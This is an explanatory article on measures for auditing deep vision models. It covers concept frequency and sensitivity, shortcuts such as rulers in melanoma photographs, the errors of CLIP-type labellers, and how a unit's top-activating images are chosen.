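# Concept frequency and concept sensitivity: measures for auditing deep vision models

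## Background: what an audit asks of a vision model

A deep vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns an output such as a diagnosis, a category or a caption. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. The trained model often works well without anyone knowing which properties of the images it uses. Concept frequency and concept sensitivity are two families of measures for finding out. A *concept* is a property of images that people can name or show by examples, such as "striped", "snowy" or "ruler beside the mole". Frequency measures count how often a concept appears among the images that most strongly activate some part of the model. Sensitivity measures record how much the model's output changes when someone changes the concept, either in the image or inside the model.

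### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the model as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. These pass through a series of layers, each doing fairly simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. A layer's *activations* are the numbers it produces for a given image.

In a convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, each layer slides small filters across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers it covers by learned weights and adds up the products. The results form a map, called a channel, of how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. Early layers mostly detect edges and colours, and later layers combine these into parts and whole objects. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues saw this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) when they trained simple classifiers on the activations of successive layers. The classifiers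 recognised colours well throughout the network, while their accuracy on objects rose in the later layers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the smallest of the paper's three models), and the model adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between patches, however far apart they are, and a small network processes each vector separately. After the last layer, a classifier computes the output from the class token's vector. A vision transformer has to learn most spatial relations from data, whereas every layer of a convolutional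 network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

Both designs end in *class scores*, or logits, with one raw number per class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier gives "melanoma" a score of 2.0 and "benign" a score of 0.5, so the probability of melanoma is about 82%. If the benign score drops to −0.5, the probability of melanoma rises to 92%, even though the melanoma score stays the same. This is one reason to measure effects on the raw score.

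An auditor can measure any part of the model. *Unit* is the general word for the part being measured, which can be a single neuron, a whole channel, a direction in a layer (a weighted combination of its neurons) or a class score. Neurons are the obvious choice but often an awkward one, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found that this problem is generally worse in vision transformers than in a common family of convolutional networks.

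A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the original model. It rewrites those activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input, and learns to reconstruct the original activations from those few. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing, and they check this much as they would for a neuron. For example, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) ranks held-out images by a feature's activation and keeps the top seven for judging whether one concept explains them.

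All such checks involve running the model on a collection of images, called the *probe set*. It need not be the training data, which the auditor often cannot get. The choice of probe set matters. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled rulers, hairs, ink and other artefacts in three public collections of skin-lesion photographs. Ruler markings appeared in 20.3% of the 19,000 images from one collection, ISIC-2019, and in none of the 200 images from another, PH2. An auditor who probed a model with PH2 alone would never see a ruler among any unit's top images, whatever the model had learned about rulers.

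### Models that place images and text in one space

An audit also needs labels for which images contain a ruler, and for large probe sets these labels increasingly come from another model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. CLIP was trained on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, which allows about a billion combinations of one image with one text. Training increased the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the true pairs and reduced that of the mismatched pairs.

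A CLIP-type model can therefore compare an image with a phrase that no one ever used as a label. An auditor encodes "a ruler" and each photograph, and gets a score for how well each photograph fits the phrase. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, used an open version of CLIP to score a probe set against the 20,000 most common English words plus lists of medical terms, a task too large to do by hand. A high score does not establish that the object is present, and the CLIP-type model makes mistakes. If it is also the model under audit, a different labeller is advisable.

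### A ruler in the photograph

Clinicians often photograph a suspicious mole with a ruler or a printed scale bar beside it. If rulers appear more often beside melanomas than beside harmless moles in the training data, a model can lower its training error by treating a ruler as evidence of melanoma. The ruler is then a *shortcut*, a concept that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for the answer.

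This has happened in a commercial product. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added six kinds of scale bar to photographs of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They ran the images with and without scale bars through a convolutional network for melanoma recognition, which its maker had trained on more than 150,000 images. Without scale bars, the network correctly classified 94 of the 107 moles (87.9%) as harmless. With four of the six kinds of bar, that share fell to between 43.9% and zero, so at worst the network classified every harmless mole as malignant. Its detection rate for melanomas did not change significantly.

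The study also tested how well the network ranked melanomas above moles, which doesn't depend on the cut-off for an alarm. Only two of the six bars made that ranking significantly worse. So at least two of the bars that greatly reduced the network's accuracy on harmless moles had no clear effect on the ranking, which suggests that they raised the scores of moles and melanomas more or less together.

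Three different questions about the ruler are easy to run together here.

- **Is the ruler encoded in the model?** That is, do the activations carry enough information to tell photographs with a ruler from photographs without one? The usual test is to train a simple classifier on the activations of a layer. A ruler is a row of high-contrast lines, and early layers detect lines, so it would be odd if the information were missing. Finding it there doesn't show that later layers do anything with it.
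- **Does the ruler appear in the images that most activate some unit?** Dreyer and colleagues looked at a melanoma classifier in this way and found a neuron, number 403, whose top images pointed to measurement scale bars. This is more specific than showing that the information is somewhere in the layer. It can still mislead, since rulers come with company. If clinicians mostly measure large lesions, a unit that responds to large lesions will collect photographs of rulers too.
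- **Does the output depend on the ruler?** This is *reliance*, and it is what a patient or a regulator would care about. Winkler and colleagues tested it directly by holding the lesion fixed and adding the bar.

Even careful work can give different answers to these questions. Dreyer and colleagues used top images to find neurons for scale bars, plasters and reddened skin, then deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. To test the pruned model, they pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs into clean images, or tinted the skin red. The model was only slightly less sensitive to these changes than the original, and a red tint still cut its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Retraining the model on images with artefacts pasted in at random greatly reduced the sensitivity. Most likely, the remaining 472 neurons also carried information about the artefacts,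 in a form that was not obvious from the top images.

### What makes it an audit

An audit is a systematic check of a model against stated expectations. Dreyer and colleagues describe it in three steps. The auditor first writes down which concepts would be valid grounds for the output and which would be spurious. The auditor then searches for the units that stand for each concept and estimates how much each unit contributes to the output. Finally, the auditor tests the model on images that contain the spurious concepts. For melanoma, the valid concepts came from a rule that dermatologists use, which covers asymmetry, ragged borders, colour, diameter and change over time. The spurious concepts were hairs, plasters, reddened skin, rulers, dark image corners and ink marks on the skin.

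The worst shortcut may be missing from the lists because nobody thought of it. Dreyer and colleagues therefore keep a third category for units that match neither list and recommend inspecting them by hand. Janizek and colleagues start with no expectations. They test tens of thousands of words and then ask which hits a doctor would accept, treating the hits as hypotheses to confirm by editing images. Both approaches eventually require someone to judge whether a concept is a legitimate reason, because no measurement on the model can settle that.

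### Why accuracy does not answer the question

Accuracy on a test set is the standard evidence that a model works, but it is very little evidence of which features the model relies on. If 90% of the melanomas in a test set have a ruler beside them and 10% of the harmless moles do, a model that answers "melanoma" whenever it detects a ruler will be right 90% of the time without using the lesion at all. A model that has learned some dermatology might have the same accuracy. Test images usually come from the same clinics and cameras as the training images, so a shortcut that worked in training also works on the test set. The paper *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* calls models that rely on such shortcuts "Clever Hans" predictors, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

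A model can score respectably while relying on artefacts. In the scale-bar study, the model cleared 87.9% of harmless moles, but a printed bar could bring that figure to zero. Accuracy can also improve while the reliance persists. In the pruning experiment, deleting the 40 neurons raised accuracy on clean images but left most of the sensitivity to artefacts in place, so someone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the repair had worked.

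Splitting the test set into images with and without rulers helps if someone has thought to label the rulers. Even then, the two groups may differ in other ways, such as lesion size. There are also some dependencies that people don't build test sets for. Janizek and colleagues found that OpenFlamingo-4B, an open model that takes images and text, gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face, neck or scalp than when it was generic skin. They doubt that ordinary benchmarks would have revealed this.

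### What heat maps over pixels show

The other common tool is the saliency map, a heat map over the image that marks the pixels that matter most for the output. The basic version computes a derivative for each pixel, which measures how fast the class score would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. A saliency map is a sensible way to check whether a model relies on a ruler in the corner of a photograph. Janizek and colleagues credit early saliency maps with showing that chest X-ray models responded to the metal markers that hospitals place in the corner of the film.

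Heat maps have trouble with concepts that have no location. The overall brightness of a photograph is a property of every pixel, and the body part that forms the background covers nearly every pixel. Even when a heat map highlights an object, it doesn't show which property of the object matters. In the scale-bar study, four kinds of bar did great damage and two did not, so something about the design of the bars made the difference. An auditor would not be able to tell from a bright patch over the bar whether it was the thickness of the line, the tick marks or the numerals.

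Kim and colleagues raise two further objections to saliency maps. Each map describes one image, so a person who wants to know about melanomas in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. The person also can't use a map to test a concept of their choosing. Kim and colleagues then measured how well people read the maps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed at the bottom, and tested each network on photographs without captions to estimate whether it used the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Their ratings correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

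That experiment tested only two saliency methods on three classes, which is too little evidence to dismiss heat maps. They may well be the better tool when the concept is position itself. When Janizek and colleagues tried their concept-based measure on synthetic images, it failed for "left versus right" and "top versus bottom", and they recommend saliency maps for such cases.

### Two measures and a name with other uses

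Concept frequency helps show whether the ruler appears in the images that most activate a unit, while concept sensitivity is meant to test whether the model's output depends on the ruler. Frequency alone can give an auditor reason to suspect this dependence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the probe set and on what else tends to appear with rulers.

An older and probably more common meaning of "concept frequency" is how often a concept occurs in a model's training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five large collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples of a concept went with roughly the same gain in performance on it. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models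 Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines a concept's frequency in a third way, as the number of natural images in which a sparse autoencoder's feature is active at all. Rulers appear in 20.3% of ISIC-2019 photographs, and this is their training-data frequency for every model trained on that collection. The share of photographs with rulers among those that most activate neuron 403, however, depends on the neuron, the model and the probe set.

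## What counts as a concept, and who decides whether an image contains it

Before anyone can count the rulers among a neuron's top images, someone has to decide what counts as a ruler and check the images for one. The *labeller*, which does the checking, can be a person, an existing dataset or a second model. Auditors define a concept in one of five ways: with example images, with pixel-level outlines, with a phrase, with words from machine-written captions, or by finding a direction in the model and then naming it. These methods take very different amounts of work, and none covers every concept.

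### Concepts fixed by images

An auditor can define the concept "striped" by collecting photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then treating whatever separates the two sets as the concept. Kim and colleagues built their sensitivity measure on this idea. It needs no word for the concept, so it suits properties that are easy to recognise but hard to describe. However, every new concept needs its own collection of images, and in *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues call this step costly and say it scales poorly. The concept also includes anything else the examples have in common. If most of the striped photographs show zebras, the concept is partly "zebra" and "savannah". If a property always appears alongside another, this method can't isolate it unless someone edits the images.

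Pixel-level annotation is more exact. *Network Dissection* (2017) merged five densely labelled datasets into one called Broden. A pixel in Broden can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reports that Broden has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours.

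Outlines let an auditor check where a unit responds as well as when. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the procedure. For each channel, the auditor keeps the patches with the top 0.5% of activations over all Broden images, then divides the area where the patches and a concept's outlines overlap by the total area they cover together. A channel counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold.

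Drawing outlines is slow, so auditors mostly reuse existing ones, which limits the concepts they can look for. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the method can only assign names that are already in the labelled dataset. Without a label for surgical ink, a channel that responds to it will get no name, or the name of something that happens to overlap with it. Broden's builders also excluded rare concepts by keeping only labels with at least ten examples, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017).

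### Concepts fixed by words

With a CLIP-type model, a phrase is enough to define a concept. Moayeri and colleagues extended this to ordinary vision models trained without text. They ran ImageNet photographs through both the ordinary model and CLIP, and trained one linear layer to predict CLIP's vector from the other model's activations. After that, adding a concept takes one pass through CLIP's text encoder. They tested the method on 28 attributes in a labelled dataset, RIVAL10, and got an average AUROC of 0.8, meaning that an image with the attribute scored higher than an image without it about four times in five.

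One danger is that every phrase gets a score, even nonsense. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that first score an image on a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. When both steps were linear, a list of random letter strings and a list of Roman law terms each gave over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. Two linear steps in a row amount to one, so the concepts in between made no difference. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that the listed concepts are meaningful.

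Tapli and colleagues propose a check on the concept list that an auditor can run beforehand. For each image, it takes the 100 highest-scoring concepts, turns their scores into probabilities and computes the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. An even spread would give 4.61. On the ImageNet classes, a list of random strings averaged 4.57, a list about Roman law 4.50 and a relevant list 3.66. The gap was much smaller on photographs of birds, where attributes chosen by people scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, so the check is probably worse at telling relevant lists from irrelevant ones when all the images look alike. Scores are also distributed differently in different CLIP-type models, so an auditor who changes the labelling model has to set a new cut-off for "contains a ruler".

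Some concepts fit badly into phrases because people rarely write them down. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale training set, truly describe a spatial relation, while the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. They gave five CLIP models multiple-choice tests:

| Type of concept | CLIP accuracy | Chance |
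|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation ("left of", "under") | 26–31% | 25% |
| Before or after an event | 52–59% | 50% |
| Negation ("not red") | 12–13% | 25% |
| Count | 43–64% | 11% |

The counting images came from the models' own training data, so that result may overstate their ability. The negation score is below chance because the models tend to ignore "not" and choose the caption whose attribute is present. An auditor's prompt "skin without a ruler" would therefore probably score higher on images that contain a ruler. More training data and larger models barely helped. Generative models, which process the image and the question together, did much better. OpenAI's o1, now two years old, got 97.6% on spatial relations and 64.7% on negation.

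Phrases with several parts are also risky. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes earlier findings that CLIP often fails to bind attributes to objects, as if it received an unordered list of words, so "red skin beside a white ruler" may score about the same as "white skin beside a red ruler" for the same image.

All of this assumes that the auditor has thought of the phrase. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gets its vocabulary from the images instead. A captioning model describes each image, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptors from the caption. This takes two model runs per image and no human labelling. It can find concepts that nobody expected, but it can also produce useless ones. The caption for a photograph of a thatched hut yielded "pot" and "bucket", but also "side", "area" and "items". Each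 entry can have at most two words, which rules out "ruler touching the lesion".

Captions also have the gaps that Kamath and colleagues found in web text. A captioner rarely mentions that there is no ruler, and if it omits a ruler that is there, the method counts the ruler as absent. Explicit instructions help. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 photographs, two captions contained a negation under a standard instruction, compared with 52 when the instructions explicitly asked for negations.

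### Directions that get their names afterwards

The remaining approach takes its concepts from the audited model itself. A sparse autoencoder, or another method that needs no labels, finds features, which are directions in a layer's activations, and someone then tries to name them. The auditor doesn't have to guess what the model has learned, but can't choose which concepts the method finds. Even if it finds no feature for rulers, the model may still respond to them through a combination of features.

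Naming features takes the most effort. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reported that vision had no equivalent of the automated naming used in language research, so people had to look at each feature's top images. For features that respond to both images and text, *Sparse CLIP* (2026) uses the words that activate each feature most as its name. This works well for "dog" and "cat", but the top words for a feature the paper calls "British" were mostly names of cities, while the images it responded to showed currency, buildings and food. *LINE* (2026) automates naming for ordinary vision models with a language model and an image generator, but it depends on how well both represent the concept, which limits its use on medical and satellite images.

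Many features may have no short name. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tried to name features after the object category that covered the largest share of their activity, and more than nine in ten of the sampled features got no name. The list of possible names held only object categories, so a feature for blur or side lighting would also have gone unnamed, and the result reflects the list as much as the features.

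### Overlooked factors: the images, the concepts and the reader

Much of the caution about concept vocabularies goes back to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues. At the time, auditors had few datasets to choose from besides Broden and one of birds. The researchers asked how much the explanations depended on things other than the audited model.

In one study, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene was explained twice, using two parts of Broden as probe sets: ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103). A simple method that predicts the network's output from concept labels linked "hockey arena" to grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20k, but to plaything and road on Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons compared. For example, it labelled neuron 239 a pool-table detector on one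 probe set and a horse detector on the other. Neurons can respond to several things, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the differences, because the name from one probe set usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other.

Concept directions also depend on the probe set. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one direction on each of two probe sets, Pascal and ADE20k, for 32 concepts. The directions recognised their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was only about 0.08. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions would also have a similarity close to zero. The researchers suspect that the mismatch comes from differences between the image collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend using a probe set that resembles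 the training data.

They next asked whether the concepts were simple enough to explain anything. If a network recognises a bedroom by first recognising a bed, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a standard network, then compared average precision for concepts and classes, adjusted for how common each was. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts such as body parts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than the five concepts that mattered most in its explanation, which ranged from toilet (39.9%) down to screen door (9.6%).

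This comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because all the scene network's layers were trained on scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of fixed activations. (Activations from a network trained on scenes gave similar results.) A model could also use a crude version of a concept, such as "large pale rectangle" for a bed, without being able to detect beds reliably. Still, if an explanation includes a concept that is hard to learn, there is reason to suspect that the concept merely correlates with whatever the model uses.

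The researchers recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw a photograph, ticked the concepts they could see and tried to work out which of four classes the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's output predicted correctly |
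|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

One study concludes that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, when existing methods used 112, 660 or all 1,197. That limit comes mainly from participants' preferences: 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Their performance did not change sharply at 32. They were already worse at recognising concepts with 16 than with 8, while their accuracy in predicting the model's output hardly changed and was barely higher than with example images. Machine labellers have since removed the limit on how many concepts an auditor can test, but there is still a limit to how many a person can take in when reading the report.

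### How labelling errors change the count

People missed more than a quarter of the concepts present, even with eight to look for. Mach

ines vary more in how well they identify concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared machine labels with expert ones. On birds, the detector Grounding DINO found over 90% of the concepts present, while LLaVA, which answers questions about images, found about 66%. On simple synthetic shapes, CLIP was the best labeller, but its precision and recall were barely above 30%.

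Parent and colleagues show that an audit can survive a good deal of this. Let *p* be the true share of images in a set that contain the concept. Suppose the labeller marks a share *α* of those images (its true positive rate) and wrongly marks a share *β* of the images without the concept (its false positive rate). On average, the share that it marks is

$$q = \alpha p + \beta(1-p) = \beta + (\alpha-\beta)\,p.$$

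Now apply this to a unit's highly activating images and to the whole probe set, and subtract. The term *β* cancels:

$$q_{\text{top}} - q_{\text{all}} = (\alpha-\beta)\,(p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{all}}).$$

The left side is the observed over-representation, and the last bracket is the true over-representation. They have the same sign as long as the labeller is more likely to mark the concept as present in an image that contains it than in one that doesn't (*α* > *β*).

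Suppose rulers appear in 20% of a unit's highly activating images and 5% of the probe set, and the labeller marks 80% of images that contain a ruler and 5% of those that don't. Among the highly activating images it marks 0.8 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 20%, which is correct only because the misses and false alarms happen to balance. Over the whole probe set it marks 0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75%. The difference shrinks from 15 points to 11.25, or 0.75 times the true value. The ratio falls much further, from 4 to about 2.3, because the false alarms nearly double the small base rate. The ratio is even less accurate for rarer concepts. With true shares of 2% and 0.5%, the true ratio is again 4, but the labeller would mark 6.5% and 5.4%, a ratio of 1.2.

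An auditor who knows the two rates can undo the shrinkage by dividing: 11.25 / 0.75 = 15. Chance is a separate problem. Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the observed difference lies within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k}+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

of its expected value, for *k* highly activating images out of *n*. With 100 images out of 10,000 and 95% confidence, this is about 15 points, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee even the sign in the ruler example. It would take 177 highly activating images. This is a worst-case bound, and the usual error is considerably smaller.

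### When the errors gather in the top images

The derivation assumes that *α* and *β* are the same for both sets of images. Its result depends heavily on this assumption, which there are good reasons to doubt.

Suppose rulers are equally common in both sets, at 5%, but the false positive rate is 0.10 among the highly activating images and 0.05 overall. The labeller marks 0.8 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 13.5% of the highly activating images and, as before, 8.75% of the probe set. Rulers now appear over-represented by 4.75 points when there is no difference at all. In general, a higher false positive rate in the top set adds

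$$(\beta_{\text{top}}-\beta)(1-p_{\text{top}})$$

to the observed difference. For a rare concept, nearly all of the gap between the two rates goes straight into the result. It can even reverse the sign. If rulers were *less* common among the highly activating images, at 2%, the labeller would still report them as over-represented, by 2.65 points. A larger sample doesn't help, since this is bias and not noise.

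If the labeller guesses from context, its error rates will differ between the two sets, because a unit's highly activating images tend to share a context. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) measured this guessing in CLIP in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They chose concepts that usually go with one class, such as a body part of a bird, and compared images of that class with the concept visible, images of that class without it, and images of another class. On birds, the average scores were 15.58, 15.61 and 12.73, so they reflected the kind of bird but not whether the part was visible. On monuments and everyday objects, images of the class without the concept had a higher average score than those with it in 40% of comparisons. If a unit responds to one kind of bird, a CLIP labeller will report that bird's typical parts throughout the unit's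 top images, even where the parts aren't visible.

Models that answer questions and write captions have a similar weakness. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) took photographs of objects that usually occur together, erased one of them, and asked open models about it. One photograph shows a skateboard with no wheels. The best score under ordinary prompting was 64.5%. Many of the questions were deliberately misleading, so a model that is simply writing a caption should do better, but average accuracy on the plainly worded questions was also only 57.8%. When models reasoned step by step, about a third of their errors came from inferring an object from the scene. *VisER* (2026) likewise found that scene context and co-occurring objects can strongly support predicting an object that isn't there. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026), captions contained more invented objects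 when the scene had more objects in it. A unit that responds more strongly to busy scenes would therefore raise the false positive rate for many concepts.

The risk of mislabelling a unit is greatest when the labeller and the audited model learned from the same data. If large moles usually appeared with rulers in that data, the labeller may report a ruler in any image of a large mole. The images that most strongly activate a unit for large moles are then the ones the labeller gets wrong, and the auditor labels the unit "ruler" even if few of those images contain one.

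Some evidence suggests that shared training data produces shared errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two architectures trained on the same dataset had more errors in common than one architecture trained on two datasets. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) favours another explanation, that some images are hard for every network. A labeller with different training data only helps if the training data is the cause. Choosing a more accurate labeller may not make its errors independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, though that study did not test image labellers.

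Parent and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. They compared three captioning models, which gave similar results, but this agreement is weak evidence if captioners share their mistakes. They also compared their labels with existing labels for types of jewellery, and the frequencies matched closely. This second check is more useful, but a bracelet is the main subject of its photograph, so the match is little evidence that the labels are accurate for objects a captioner might infer from the background.

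People are a better check here because their mistakes differ from those of machines. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that machine classifiers resembled one another more than they resembled people, even with different training labels or architectures. The top set is usually small enough for a person to label in full, and a random sample is enough to estimate the base rate. The two sets are mixed so that the person, who labels one concept at a time, doesn't know which images came from the top set. If the auditor needs labels for the whole probe set, experts can label a small portion of the images and a statistical model can extend their judgements to similar ones. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) found that this method substantially improved on machine labels alone, and that more expert labels improved it further.

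## Which images count as highly activating

Once the labels are available, the auditor still has to decide which images to count. A unit's *highly activating images* are the probe images on which its activation is highest, but this definition allows many ways of selecting them. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) complain that papers select these images differently, with "little to no justification", and they therefore advise caution about their own comparison of methods.

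Which images count as highly activating depends largely on the unit. If the unit is the class score for melanoma, the top set is the photographs with the highest melanoma scores, which will share ragged borders and dark colours as well as any rulers. A single neuron usually gives a more specific set, but a layer of 512 neurons gives 512 sets, and the auditor then has to find out how each neuron affects the output.

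### One number per image

A convolutional channel produces a map of activations, so the auditor has to reduce each map to one number before ranking the images. The usual options are the maximum and the average, which can rank the same images in opposite orders. For example, in a 7 by 7 map, a small ruler in the corner of one photograph might give an activation of 10 at two positions and zero at the other 47, for a maximum of 10 and an average of 0.41. Skin texture in another photograph might give a weak activation of 2 everywhere, so its maximum and average are both 2. The ruler photograph ranks first by maximum but second by average, so an auditor who uses the average may find hardly any rulers among the top images for a channel that responds strongly to them.

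The maximum therefore seems better for small objects, although an unusually high activation at one position can then put an image at the top of the ranking. Averaging makes sense in some layers, too. ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, average each channel's map after the last convolutional layer, so the classifier receives the average.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses the average over patches to pick the images from which a feature is named, but the maximum to compute the feature's activation for a whole image. The choice between average and maximum can affect which description of a neuron looks right. Bai and colleagues showed human raters the images with the highest average activation, but concede that using the highest maximum would probably have been fairer to one of the rival methods.

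### A fixed number or a threshold

The simplest rule takes the same number of most activating images for every unit. Suppose 30 photographs in the probe set show a blue dye and a unit responds to nothing else. A top set of 100 then contains those 30 and 70 others on which the unit is barely active. The concept frequency of the dye can't exceed 30%, even though the unit detects it perfectly.

A threshold avoids this filler but selects very different numbers of images for different channels. With 10,000 images and 49 positions in each, Network Dissection's top 0.5% is 2,450 positions. These could come from as few as 50 images if the channel responds to whole backgrounds, or as many as 2,450 if it responds to small objects.

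Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) combined the two rules in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They took each neuron's top 50 out of about 23,000 captioned images and treated the neuron as responding to the picture only if more than four patches exceeded a set activation. A rule like this would discard most of the filler in the dye example.

A fixed number of images also covers a different share of probe sets of different sizes, since the top 100 is 1% of 10,000 images but 0.2% of 50,000. The content of the probe set matters at least as much. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the same neuron was identified as a pool-table detector with one probe set and a horse detector with another.

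### Whole image or crop

The labeller can look at the whole photograph or only at a crop around the place where the unit responded. Crops help when a unit responds to large lesions and its highly activating images therefore often include rulers. Cropping around the lesion removes most of the rulers, so the auditor can see that the unit isn't responding to them. Crops also give the labeller less context to guess from.

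Cropping can mislead too. Bai and colleagues describe a neuron in an early layer whose crops showed only the colour blue, while the whole images suggested an aquatic theme. They count this in favour of including whole images, which seems debatable because "blue" may well be the better description of a neuron that early in the network. Their other example is more convincing. The crops for a neuron in a later layer were too narrow to caption reliably, while the whole images clearly showed dogs.

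In vision transformers, attention moves information between patches, so the patch with the highest activation may not be the one that caused it. A crop around that patch can therefore leave out the cause. Whether the auditor uses crops or whole photographs, the base rate has to come from the same kind of image. Crops contain fewer objects than photographs, so comparing top crops with whole photographs would make almost every concept look rare.

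### What the top images leave out

The main objection to counting concepts in a top set is that the set may not represent the unit. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on a ResNet-50 with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the result for each photograph changed. The impact *I*(*x*) on a photograph *x* combines the change in accuracy with the change in loss (an error measure that also reflects the model's confidence), each as a fraction of the model's total. The share of a channel's impact that falls on the fraction *β* of photographs with the highest activations is then

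$$TI(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top }\beta}|I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all }x}|I(x)|}.$$

| Photographs with the highest activations | Average share of the channel's total impact |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

One well-known method for describing neurons uses only the top 15 images and another uses only the top 100, so both leave out images that account for more than 98% of the average channel's impact.

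This is a strong reason not to treat the top set as a full description of a unit, but a weaker reason not to use it to look for shortcuts. The top 100 photographs are 0.2% of the total but account for 1.5% of the impact, so their average impact is more than seven times the overall average. In the last block of layers, it is about ten times. The sum also ignores signs, so tiny changes in opposite directions add up over thousands of photographs instead of cancelling out, which may exaggerate the importance of weak activations. If rulers appear in only 0.2% of photographs, a neuron that determines the diagnosis in those cases could still have most of its total impact on other photographs.

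More worryingly, lower activations can correspond to a different concept. Neuron 136, in the last block of the same network, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but the images that activate it less strongly mostly show dogs and similar animals. The existing methods that Oikarinen and Weng tried did not reveal this.

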